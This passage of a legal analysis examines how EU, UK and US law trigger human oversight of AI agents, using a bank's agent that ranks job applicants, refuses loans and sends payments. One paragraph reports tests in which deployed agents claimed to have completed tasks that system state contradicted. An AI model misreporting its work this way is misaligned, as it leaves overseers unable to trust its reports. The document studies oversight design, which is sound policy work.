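*In Principle* sets out two ways to read this part of Article 14(4). If the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output is a separate requirement, the Act in effect bans high-risk systems with irreversible outputs, which would include some medical devices and systems that run critical infrastructure. Wojdyło prefers to read the listed abilities as alternatives, so that the overseer must be able either to undo the output or to decide beforehand not to use the system in that case. If the output can't be undone, only the second option is left,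 so the overseer has to see each case before the output takes effect.

Wojdyło's example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it classifies as cheating. A removed student cannot sit that exam again, so a person must review each removal before it happens, with enough time to examine the evidence. But the stop button may be meant only to prevent the next mistake, so a provider could satisfy that requirement with oversight after a removal.

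The inference is sound, but it establishes the need for a chance to intervene, which isn't quite the same as approval. The software company could instead make the agent hold each outgoing e-mail for thirty minutes, during which staff could cancel it. If the employee is at lunch, the e-mail goes out after the delay, whereas an approval rule would hold it until someone approved it. Approval is clearly safer for rare and grave actions, but a delay may be enough for routine messages.

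Wojdyło also applies the strict standard to *systems* with irreversible outputs and to every process such a system carries out. Taken literally, this would require prior review of every complaint summary because the bank agent can also send e-mail. The reasoning, however, depends on an output being irreversible, so it supports prior review of the e-mail but not of the summary.

Nannini and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which an action needs a check beforehand if its irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as judged in the provider's risk management. An e-mail confirming the time of a job interview is as irreversible as one that sends a customer's file to the wrong accountant, but a mistake in the confirmation would harm hardly anyone. Their test fits Articles 9 and 14(2) better than irreversibility alone, although it depends heavily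 on the provider's judgment of which risks are acceptable.

### Setting the level for each action

Nannini and colleagues have also worked out how software could choose the level of oversight while an agent is running. They classify actions at four levels: domain, process, decision type and action instance. For the bank's third action, the domain would be lending, the process consumer loan applications, the decision type a refusal, and the instance the refusal of one applicant this morning.

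Each level inherits the legal labels, risk profile and responsible staff of the level above, unless someone has entered an exception. When the agent proposes an action, the software finds the action's place in the hierarchy and adds what it can measure at that moment: how confident the model is, whether the data have drifted from what is normal, and who could be affected. It then selects a form of oversight, from an audit afterwards to approval beforehand. For example, a credit score close to the cut-off makes a mistake more likely, so the case goes to closer review, and two refusals could therefore be treated differently.

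An approval step need not stop all of the agent's work either. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software track which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval. While a loan officer considers the refusal, the agent could continue with the complaints inbox. After the officer decides, the software would reassess the dependent steps before letting them run, because circumstances may have changed.

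The paper describes this graduated choice for each action as an Article 14 requirement for agents, and adds that no existing infrastructure provides it. This overstates what Article 14 requires. A provider that had a competent person decide every loan refusal, with good information and enough time, would satisfy the demand for proportionate oversight of refusals without measuring the model's confidence. The paper also acknowledges that Article 14(4) does not prescribe intervention beforehand in every case. The four-level order is best understood as one careful way to comply, and it shows that grading by action can be precise enough to defend.

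In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) similarly argues that an agent's every consequential action needs a recorded decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, and that aggregate figures cannot satisfy Article 14. Sirkkavaara develops a tool that makes such records, and so has an interest in the answer. The post also treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, although the article binds providers. Remy Wehrung replied that permanent clearance of every step would be excessive, and that the prior question is why an agent holds permissions to read, export and delete data all at once. Sirkkavaara answered that banks already score every transaction by computer and refer only a small fraction to staff, which shows that software can make a decision about every action while people approve very few.

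### Whether a person can follow the agent

All of this assumes that a person can understand what the agent is about to do, which Gardhouse and colleagues call naive. They argue that Article 14(4) presupposes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents may act faster than any person can read, and several may work together. A kill-switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified them in advance, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

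The software company may not understand the agent much better than the bank does. Companies that build agents usually buy the underlying model from another developer, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not make that developer disclose enough for close oversight. They also note that oversight can be costly enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent.

Much of this objection concerns live supervision, in which somebody has to notice a problem and react before the harm spreads. Prior approval removes that time pressure, since the agent stops by default and there is nothing yet to undo. The doubt about legibility remains, but it affects some actions much more than others. An employee can judge a €480 payment from the amount, the account and the payee, without knowing how the agent arrived at it. A ranking or a loan refusal is harder to judge, because its correctness depends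 on the reasons behind it. These are the actions that make the bank's agent high-risk, so Article 14 applies most clearly where an approver most needs a good explanation and is least likely to get one.

Approvers also need to know that what they see is true. Nannini and colleagues report tests by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents said they had completed a task although the state of the system contradicted them. An approval screen should therefore display the actual command the agent is about to issue and the documents it relied on, rather than only the agent's own summary.

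### Setting the terms in advance

People who can't follow an agent's every step can still decide beforehand what it may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, where the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back. That person later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

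The paper's running example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would take up the time the agent was meant to save, but only occasional reviews of overall patterns would be too coarse to reflect commitments such as confidentiality.

Action-tiered approval is a simple form of such an agenda, in which the high tier lists the conditions for handing control back. Baum and colleagues would add conditions such as uncertainty, unfamiliar situations and signs that the agent is drifting over many actions. They consider the approach compatible with Article 14, and link the hand-back conditions and technical limits to the ability to override and stop the system.

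Approval by action is weakest when an action meets none of the conditions for requiring approval. The action takes effect before anyone can override it, and a general rule set last month is not a decision about that "particular situation". The bank can repair a reversible mistake after inspecting it later, but it must foresee the types of action that could cause irreversible ones. This is easier because an agent can act only through the tools it has, so the bank can review the list and require approval for any tool it hasn't expressly cleared. This works poorly if one of the tools lets the agent write and run arbitrary code.

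A bank that writes its own agenda also takes a legal risk. Baum and colleagues leave open whether doing so could count as a substantial modification of the system, which would make the bank its provider under Article 25. The risk seems small if the software company made the tiers adjustable and assessed the range of settings before sale, because a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment. A bank that removed a required approval step would face a much greater legal risk.

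Baum and colleagues are not confident that today's agents meet the conditions of their framework. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary and current technology can't deliver it, organisations should postpone high-risk deployments. This matters for the proportionality argument because proportionate oversight must still be effective, so a provider can't justify a weak check by showing that a better one is impossible.

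### The Spanish supervisor's stricter advice

The guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), leaves less room for a tier of actions that run without approval. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. It advises against letting the system act and reviewing the results afterwards, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The guide is not binding, and the agency intended to update it after the 2026 amendments to the Act.

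The guide gives two examples. In the first, a smart insulin pump proposes a dose, which a doctor confirms or adjusts before the patient receives it. In the second, a public body's system proposes an amount of aid for a family, and an official checks the family's circumstances before settling the award. In both, each "action" is a decision about a person. Neither example involves a system that opens thirty files and runs a dozen searches to reach one decision. The guide also acknowledges that human intervention in every action is often impossible. For the bank's agent, this most naturally means that a person should validate the ranking and the refusal, while the agent reads the files on its own.

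AESIA also proposes a way to test whether approval is more than a formality. The provider would supply a "forced error" mode, for use only in test environments, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. For example, the system might recommend an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, which a doctor would have to notice and correct. The bank could run the same kind of test with fictitious loan applications. The results would partly measure whether people oversee the system "effectively", and would be better evidence than a long record of approvals.

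### The ranking and the refusal

Article 14 allows action-tiered approval for both the ranking and the refusal but doesn't require it, since the text nowhere makes prior approval depend on an action's stakes or reversibility. The tiers can still help the provider show that oversight matches the risk. A provider would probably breach the article if it offered no opportunity to intervene before an irreversible action that gravely threatens someone's rights.

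For the ranking (B), oversight matters most when somebody acts on the list. The agent can produce the list without prior approval, because a recruiter can still ignore it, reorder it or read the applications from scratch. The recruiter must be able to see why the agent placed people where it did. Article 14(4) addresses over-reliance particularly for systems that give information or recommendations, such as a ranked list, where a recruiter may never open the files at the bottom. If the bank lets the agent automatically reject everyone below tenth place, the ranking determines who is rejected, and the approval step should come before the rejections go out.

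The refusal (C) is harder because it is only partly reversible. The bank can literally reverse the output by withdrawing its refusal next week, but it cannot bring back the car or flat that the applicant lost in the meantime. Since Article 14(2) is about risks to people, the lasting effect on the applicant should matter more than the bank's ability to change its records.

Under AESIA's advice, a loan officer would validate every refusal. Wojdyło's approach in In Principle would allow later review of contested refusals if the bank could undo them. That seems too little for an applicant with a deadline, and many people never contest a refusal. A defensible middle course would be for a loan officer to review a refusal before it is issued if the score is close to the cut-off, the information is incomplete or the applicant has a deadline. The agent could issue the remaining refusals itself, subject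 to sampling and a quick review on request.

Article 14 may allow that arrangement if the provider can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The bank would still need to check it against Article 22 of the GDPR, where the trigger is the refusal's effect on the applicant.

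## A serious effect on a person as the trigger: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR already binds the bank as the controller, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. Article 22 applies to any software, whatever its maker says it is for.

### Three conditions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

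The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble. According to the recital, a decision may include a "measure", and its two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. These are very close to the bank's actions C and B.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or obligations, as cancelling a contract does. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The AEPD's guide to agents uses a test from older guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities. A decision meets the test if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in extreme cases exclude or discriminate against them. Refusing someone a loan can easily meet this test.

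The same guide describes an agent that falls outside the article. It follows events on the internet, summarises them and sends the summaries to employees based on their declared interests. Even if the agent does this without supervision, it makes no Article 22 decision because it has no significant effect on anyone. An agent's autonomy is therefore not enough to trigger the article.

Article 22 can also apply to favourable decisions. A loan contract creates legal obligations, so on the article's wording an automatic approval is a decision just as a refusal is. A bank that lets an AI agent approve loans by itself and sends only the refusals to a loan officer still has to justify the automated approvals, although borrowers who got their loans will seldom complain.

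### A prohibition, or a right that somebody has to use

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" such a decision, and lawyers disagreed about what that means. It could work like a right to object, letting the bank automate its refusals until an applicant asks it not to, or it could make automated refusals unlawful from the start unless an exception applies.

The wording and placement of Article 22 favour the first reading. The article is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and it lacks the explicit ban the legislator used in Article 9, under which processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited".

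The structure of the article favours the second reading. One of the exceptions covers people who have given explicit consent. If paragraph 1 only allowed people to object, that exception would serve almost no purpose, since people rarely consent to something and also object to it. Paragraph 3 also supports this reading, because it gives a right to human intervention to people whose cases fall under the contract and consent exceptions. If paragraph 1 only let people ask for a human, those people would have much the same protection as everybody else.

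The CJEU chose the second reading, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" that can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually. The court spent only two sentences on the point and could have argued it more fully, but the result makes sense in practice. Many rejected applicants never learn that a computer rejected them, so a right to object would be of little use to them. Under a prohibition, a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint, and the bank needs to know which exception it relies on before the agent sends its first refusal.

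### The exceptions, and review afterwards

The first of Article 22(2)'s three exceptions covers a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. A lender has to make a decision before it can sign a loan agreement, but it is less clear that the decision has to be *automated*. If a small bank receives twenty applications a day, an officer could read them. A lender that receives thousands and promises an answer within a minute has a better case, although a critic could reply that its own promise created the need for automation.

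The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the people concerned. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

The third exception is explicit consent. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if the bank turns away everyone who withholds it. Applicants have a real choice if they can get either an instant answer from the agent or an officer's answer in three days. For a small bank, consent is probably the safest of the three exceptions.

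Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum in any national law passed under the second exception. Because the applicant chooses whether to use these rights, later review satisfies Article 22(3), and no person has to approve the refusal before it is sent.

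Article 14 of the AI Act might allow the bank to have a loan officer check the borderline refusals while the agent issues the clear ones. The clear refusals are solely automated decisions, so Article 22 allows them if an exception applies and applicants can get a real review. Without an exception, they conflict with the article, however confident the agent is. Limiting the agent to small loans would probably not help, because recital 71 gives the refusal of online credit as an example without any minimum amount.

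Under Article 22, the stakes of a decision matter only in determining whether the article applies. Above that threshold, the same rules cover the refusal of €500 and the refusal of €50,000. Reversibility isn't a condition, although an irreversible effect is more likely to count as lasting.

Even when an exception permits the decision, Article 22(4) forbids basing it on sensitive data, such as health information, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law based on substantial public interest allows it. Both cases require suitable safeguards. This rule is particularly hard to follow when one agent does several jobs. Suppose a customer explains in a complaint that she missed a payment during cancer treatment, and a month later she applies for a loan. If the complaint is still in the agent's memory, her illness may influence a refusal. The AEPD lists a failure to divide up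 an agent's memory among the threats to data protection. A loan officer who approves the refusal may not know what was in the agent's memory, so the bank has to separate complaint handling from loan decisions in the system itself.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how creditworthy consumers are. It assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. The resulting score expresses the probability that she will, for example, repay a loan.

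A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

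OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU had never had to interpret Article 22 before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

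People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Wiesbaden judges worried that if only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the lender would have to give it but generally would not have it. The CJEU agreed, reasoning that treating the score as a mere preparatory step would create a risk that the companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

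The CJEU then found all three conditions met. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and the calculation was profiling. The effect was serious enough because the Wiesbaden court had established that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Where the score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision, and the agency needs an exception. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, partly because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

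The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The finding that a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases" was about one market, and a court might accept less. It also covered only low scores, so a score may be decisive for the people who fail even if the lender looks closely at those who pass.

It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a score that a bank produces for its own use. The argument about circumvention involves three parties, and a bank that calculates the score itself cannot claim to lack information about how it was produced. This probably matters less than it seems, because if the bank's officer simply follows the score, the refusal itself is solely automated and Article 22 applies to it directly.

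### Which step is the decision?

In SCHUFA, only the score and the refusal could have counted as the decision. With an agent, many more steps could count. To refuse a loan, a bank's agent might read the applicant's payslips, calculate a score, compare it with a cut-off, write a letter and send it.

The comparison with the cut-off looks most like a decision, and the e-mail only communicates it. But if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, SCHUFA suggests that the decision was made earlier, when the score was calculated. Action-tiered approval would normally miss that step because calculating a score changes nothing outside the agent. It would first apply to the e-mail, when the outcome is already fixed. An officer who checks only the letter's tone and address has not made the decision. For the approval to count under Article 22, the officer must be able to reconsider the score and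 the facts behind it.

Suppose the agent misreads a monthly income of €3,400 as €340, and this mistake leads to the refusal. It would still be odd to call reading the payslip a decision, because Recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and copying a number involves no such evaluation. The GDPR deals with such mistakes separately, by requiring personal data to be accurate.

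The line is less clear when the agent describes what it reads. If it records an applicant's income as "irregular", that is already a judgment about her, and a later step may treat the label as disqualifying. It would help to ask whether the step evaluates the person and whether the outcome nearly always follows from it. If both are true, the label is hard to distinguish from SCHUFA's score. This test goes slightly beyond what the CJEU decided, but it follows the court's reasoning and avoids treating every line of an agent's working notes as a legal decision.

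Agents can also recreate the three-party situation. The bank's agent might query a fraud-checking service run by another company, get the answer "high risk" and refuse the loan. If that company acts as a controller in its own right, as SCHUFA did, it may be making prohibited decisions about people whose loan applications it never sees. If it only processes data on the bank's instructions, responsibility stays with the bank.

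The bank can roughly gauge how strongly its staff rely on the agent by counting how often they depart from its recommendations. Two departures in a thousand cases would suggest heavy reliance but wouldn't prove it, because the officers may have studied each file and agreed. AESIA recommends using deliberate errors to test oversight under the AI Act, and these would provide better evidence here too. If officers approve refusals based on a score falsified for the test, the score is determining their decisions.

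### When a person's involvement counts

The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes the European guidelines, under which a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, but Article 22 does not apply if a person reviews a recommendation, considers other factors and then makes the final decision.

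Most arrangements lie between those two, so the AEPD recommends examining several aspects of the person's position:

- Authority. A prison officer may receive a computed prediction that an inmate will reoffend, but can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision on parole. The officer's involvement therefore counts for nothing.
- Competence. Only a health professional in the relevant specialty can dispute an automated diagnosis with knowledge of the facts.
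- Independence. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many results they may dispute, or make trouble for those who do.
- Diligence. People who are free to disagree with a machine may still defer to it. The process needs continuous review, and in some cases more than one supervisor.
- Means. The person needs a procedure and software that allow intervention at the right moment, and information about the individual, the system's limits and anything relevant that it ignored.
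- Time. A reviewer who had to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, would need to read 21 pages a minute.

An agent makes the last of these harder to satisfy, because it can prepare cases much faster than people can read them. If it sends one officer 200 refusals to review in a four-hour morning, the officer has an average of 72 seconds for each. The bank could hire more officers or slow the agent down, but slowing it down would remove much of the reason for buying it.

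Under "means", the AEPD also expects the person to be able to intervene before the organisation applies the decision to the individual. It mentions cases where the effect comes too quickly for this, such as boarding a flight or entering a gym. Human involvement therefore has two functions under Article 22. If a person really makes the decision beforehand, the article does not apply. Human review afterwards, on request, is a safeguard that is enough only if one of the exceptions already allows the automated decision.

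These criteria are a regulator's recommendations, not part of the GDPR's text. A court could weigh them differently, and it is unclear how many a reviewer can fail to meet before their involvement becomes a formality. The authority to change the outcome is probably essential, because a reviewer without it isn't making the decision.

### The bank's seven actions

The table applies these tests to the agent's morning. It assumes that no member of staff intervenes unless the entry mentions one.

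| Action | Is it a decision about a person? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Complaint summary | No; staff decide the complaint | No, unless they settle it on the summary alone |
| B. Ranking of job applicants | Yes, for anyone whose place on the list settles the outcome | Probably |
| C. Loan refusal | Yes | Yes |
| D. Customer's file e-mailed to an accountant | No | No |
| E. €480 paid to a new payee | Not normally | No |
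| F. Production table deleted | No; it holds no personal data | No |
| G. Code change to the payment system | No; it is not directed at anyone in particular | No |

It is unclear whether Article 22 applies to the ranking, because human involvement may differ between applicants. Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter carefully reads the top ten files. A human decides about those ten, but nobody considers the other 190, so the ranking alone determines their outcome. SCHUFA supports this view, since the score there was also decisive mainly for people who did badly.

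Article 22 has little to do with how dangerous an action is. Sending the €480 to a fraudster is a serious mistake, but the agent is carrying out a transaction, not evaluating the customer. If the agent instead judges her behaviour suspicious and freezes her account, so that she can't pay her rent, that is much more likely to be a decision with a significant effect on her. Article 22 may therefore apply to a precaution such as the freeze but not to the mistaken payment.

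The AEPD places e-mails like the one to the accountant under the controller's general duty to manage risk. The approval points it recommends also fall under that duty. A faulty code change could do more damage than any of the other actions, but even a large loss would not make it a decision about an individual customer.

### An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act combines a system-based trigger with a decision-based one. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

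Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer studies an agent's recommendation and refuses the loan after real thought, Article 22 no longer applies, but the applicant can still ask for an explanation under Article 86. Conversely, a solely automated decision with serious effects falls under Article 22 but not Article 86 if the system is outside the high-risk class. A bank's agent that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud could be an example, because Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness.

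The bank's refusal of a loan meets both parts of the trigger, and so does its ranking once the bank rejects somebody based on it. Each of the other five actions lacks at least one part. The right to an explanation can have little effect until the high-risk rules start to apply, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides for such an explanation.

Article 86 does not mention human approval. It entitles the applicant to an account of what happened, which may be that the agent did nearly everything. An officer who approved a refusal without understanding it would struggle to write that account, so the article gives the bank a practical reason to record who decided and why.

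### The proposed rewrite

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a bill called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* gives the bill's reference as COM(2025) 837. The bill is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement of when solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical difference would be small if the same three exceptions remained the only lawful cases, because the CJEU already reads the article that way. A court might still be more lenient in a doubtful case if the text is worded as a permission.

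Another change in the Commission's text would matter more to the bank. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, so the bank would no longer have to explain why an officer can't read twenty applications a day. It could let the agent refuse loans and offer review afterwards, which would remove most of the conflict between Article 22 and the free tier of an approval scheme.

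The member states have been less enthusiastic. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22 altogether, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that the draft of 21 May 2026 kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts into recital 38. The bank could still cite the recital in court, but a recital can only guide a court, not bind it. Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's version, regards the move as a loss.

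The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on personal data, biometric checks and AI training but mentions none on automated decisions, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived. The European Parliament had no position yet and faced more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have a position in February. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, and until they succeed the bank has to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

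The May draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities work together, write guidelines on the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. If that task stays in the draft through the negotiations, the Board could address a question SCHUFA left open, which is how heavily a later step must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision.

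## Decision-based triggers in the United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the article on automated decisions. California and Colorado have written their own rules. In all three places, a decision that seriously affects someone still triggers the duty. The laws differ on what a firm must do next and on whether putting a person in the process removes the duty.

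### The UK's wider permission to automate

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A keeps the EU's threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. It also defines "solely automated", which the EU text does not, as meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

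The consequences have changed more than the trigger. In the EU, a solely automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless a contract, a law or the person's consent permits it. In the UK, it is lawful if the controller has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offers safeguards, unless one of two restrictions applies. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK bank could therefore let its agent refuse loans (C) without asking for consent or showing that the contract made automation necessary.

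Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the bank must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations, give her human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains these safeguards in draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under that guidance, the bank has to explain the particular refusal, so an applicant might need to know which data the agent used, what period they covered and which risk factors it found. The bank must act on a challenge within a month, or three months if the case is complex.

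Reversibility is a minor factor in the same guidance. The way a firm lets people make representations should depend partly on whether the decision's effects can be reversed or softened in time. A one-month deadline is little help to an applicant who will lose a flat on Friday, so this factor supports a faster review for her, but not human approval of the refusal before it goes out.

#### Sensitive data

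Article 22B contains both restrictions. Under one, a firm cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", purposes that the law has approved in advance, as its legal basis for a solely automated decision. The other concerns sensitive data and is much more important for an agent with a memory.

A significant decision based even partly on sensitive data may not be solely automated unless the firm meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the firm use. Read literally, this means that consent to the use of a medical record would not be enough if the agent also used bank statements that the consent didn't mention. The second is that a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case there must also be a substantial public interest. A decision on an ordinary consumer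 loan would rarely meet the second condition.

If a UK bank's AI agent uses what a customer's complaint revealed about her cancer treatment, a person must be meaningfully involved before the bank refuses her a loan, unless the bank has suitable consent. This is the closest the UK articles come to requiring prior approval. The requirement depends on the kind of data, not on the size of the loan or whether the bank can reverse the refusal.

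#### Weaker and stronger versions for the state

Section 80 also changed the rules for the police and the intelligence services. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it.

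The police are subject to a test of meaningful human involvement like the one for businesses, but only adverse effects count. They may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected doesn't have to ask for this review and may not know about the decision.

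### The ICO on reviewers and agents

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets criteria for meaningful human involvement, most of which resemble those of Spain's AEPD. Two points matter particularly for agents. The reviewer has to apply the criteria to every decision, so checking a sample of automated refusals does not make the whole batch human decisions. Designing or building a system also does not count as involvement, because that work happens long before anyone submits an application.

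Careful instructions to an agent would therefore not make a person meaningfully involved in the agent's refusals. The ICO does allow for simple rules. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects the others only applies a human decision. The same is probably true of a bank's rule against lending to anyone under 18. An instruction to refuse applicants who seem unreliable would be different, because the agent has to evaluate each person to follow it.

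The bank could still have a loan officer review the borderline refusals and let the agent issue the clear ones. In the UK, the bank would normally have to provide the safeguards for the clear refusals but would not also need an exception.

On the ranking of job applicants (B), the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO spoke to regarded their recruitment software as support for human decisions. In its case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates may still have had a human decision.

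The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) still described the guidance as unfinished in August. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the duty to prepare that code began on 12 May, and publication was expected later in the year.

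The ICO has promised, in its 2026/27 work plan, to publish guidance on agents. Its existing draft guidance already covers some of what they do. *What is ADM?* (2026) explains that using AI to summarise a meeting will rarely be a significant decision, and the agent's complaint summary (A) looks similar. Freezing someone's account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so they could settle whether clicking "approve" on an agent's prompt is enough.

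### California's test of replacement

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which implements the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), adopted its regulations on 24 July 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, but the part on automated decisions starts on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CPPA automated decision-making regulations*.

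California's rules apply when a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" to make a significant decision. They define significance mainly by subject: financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and contract work, and healthcare. A firm therefore doesn't have to work out how badly a refusal affects a given person, which the GDPR requires. The loan refusal and the job ranking both fall under the listed subjects.

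The definition of the technology largely determines what the rules cover. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes it as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (*CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*).

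An earlier draft was much broader, also covering technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses the output as a key factor. ETO AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* reproduces the draft's example, a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a decision about a consumer. The draft would have covered a loan officer who gave the agent's score great weight but really did examine the file, whereas the final rules do not.

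If California's rules apply, people can find out how the business used the technology in a decision about them, and in many cases can opt out of its use. The opt-out comes close to a right to have a human make the decision, but only for people who ask. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

The hiring process falls outside the rules if a recruiter reads all the applications and treats the agent's ranking as one piece of information. If the recruiter never opens some of the files, those applicants could argue, as under the GDPR, that nobody was involved in rejecting them. Loan refusals would also fall outside the rules if an officer properly examined each one.

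The CCPA exempts personal information that banks and other financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. This exemption covers most of a consumer's loan file, so the regulations would apply to the refusal only to the extent that the agent relied on other data. They apply more clearly to the bank's job applicants, if the bank is large enough for the CCPA to cover it.

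### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's governor signed the state's first AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but it never took effect. The law combined a decision-based trigger with a system-based one. An AI system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, and its developers and deployers would then have had duties covering the whole system. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* mentions risk management among them. People who received an adverse decision would have been able to appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

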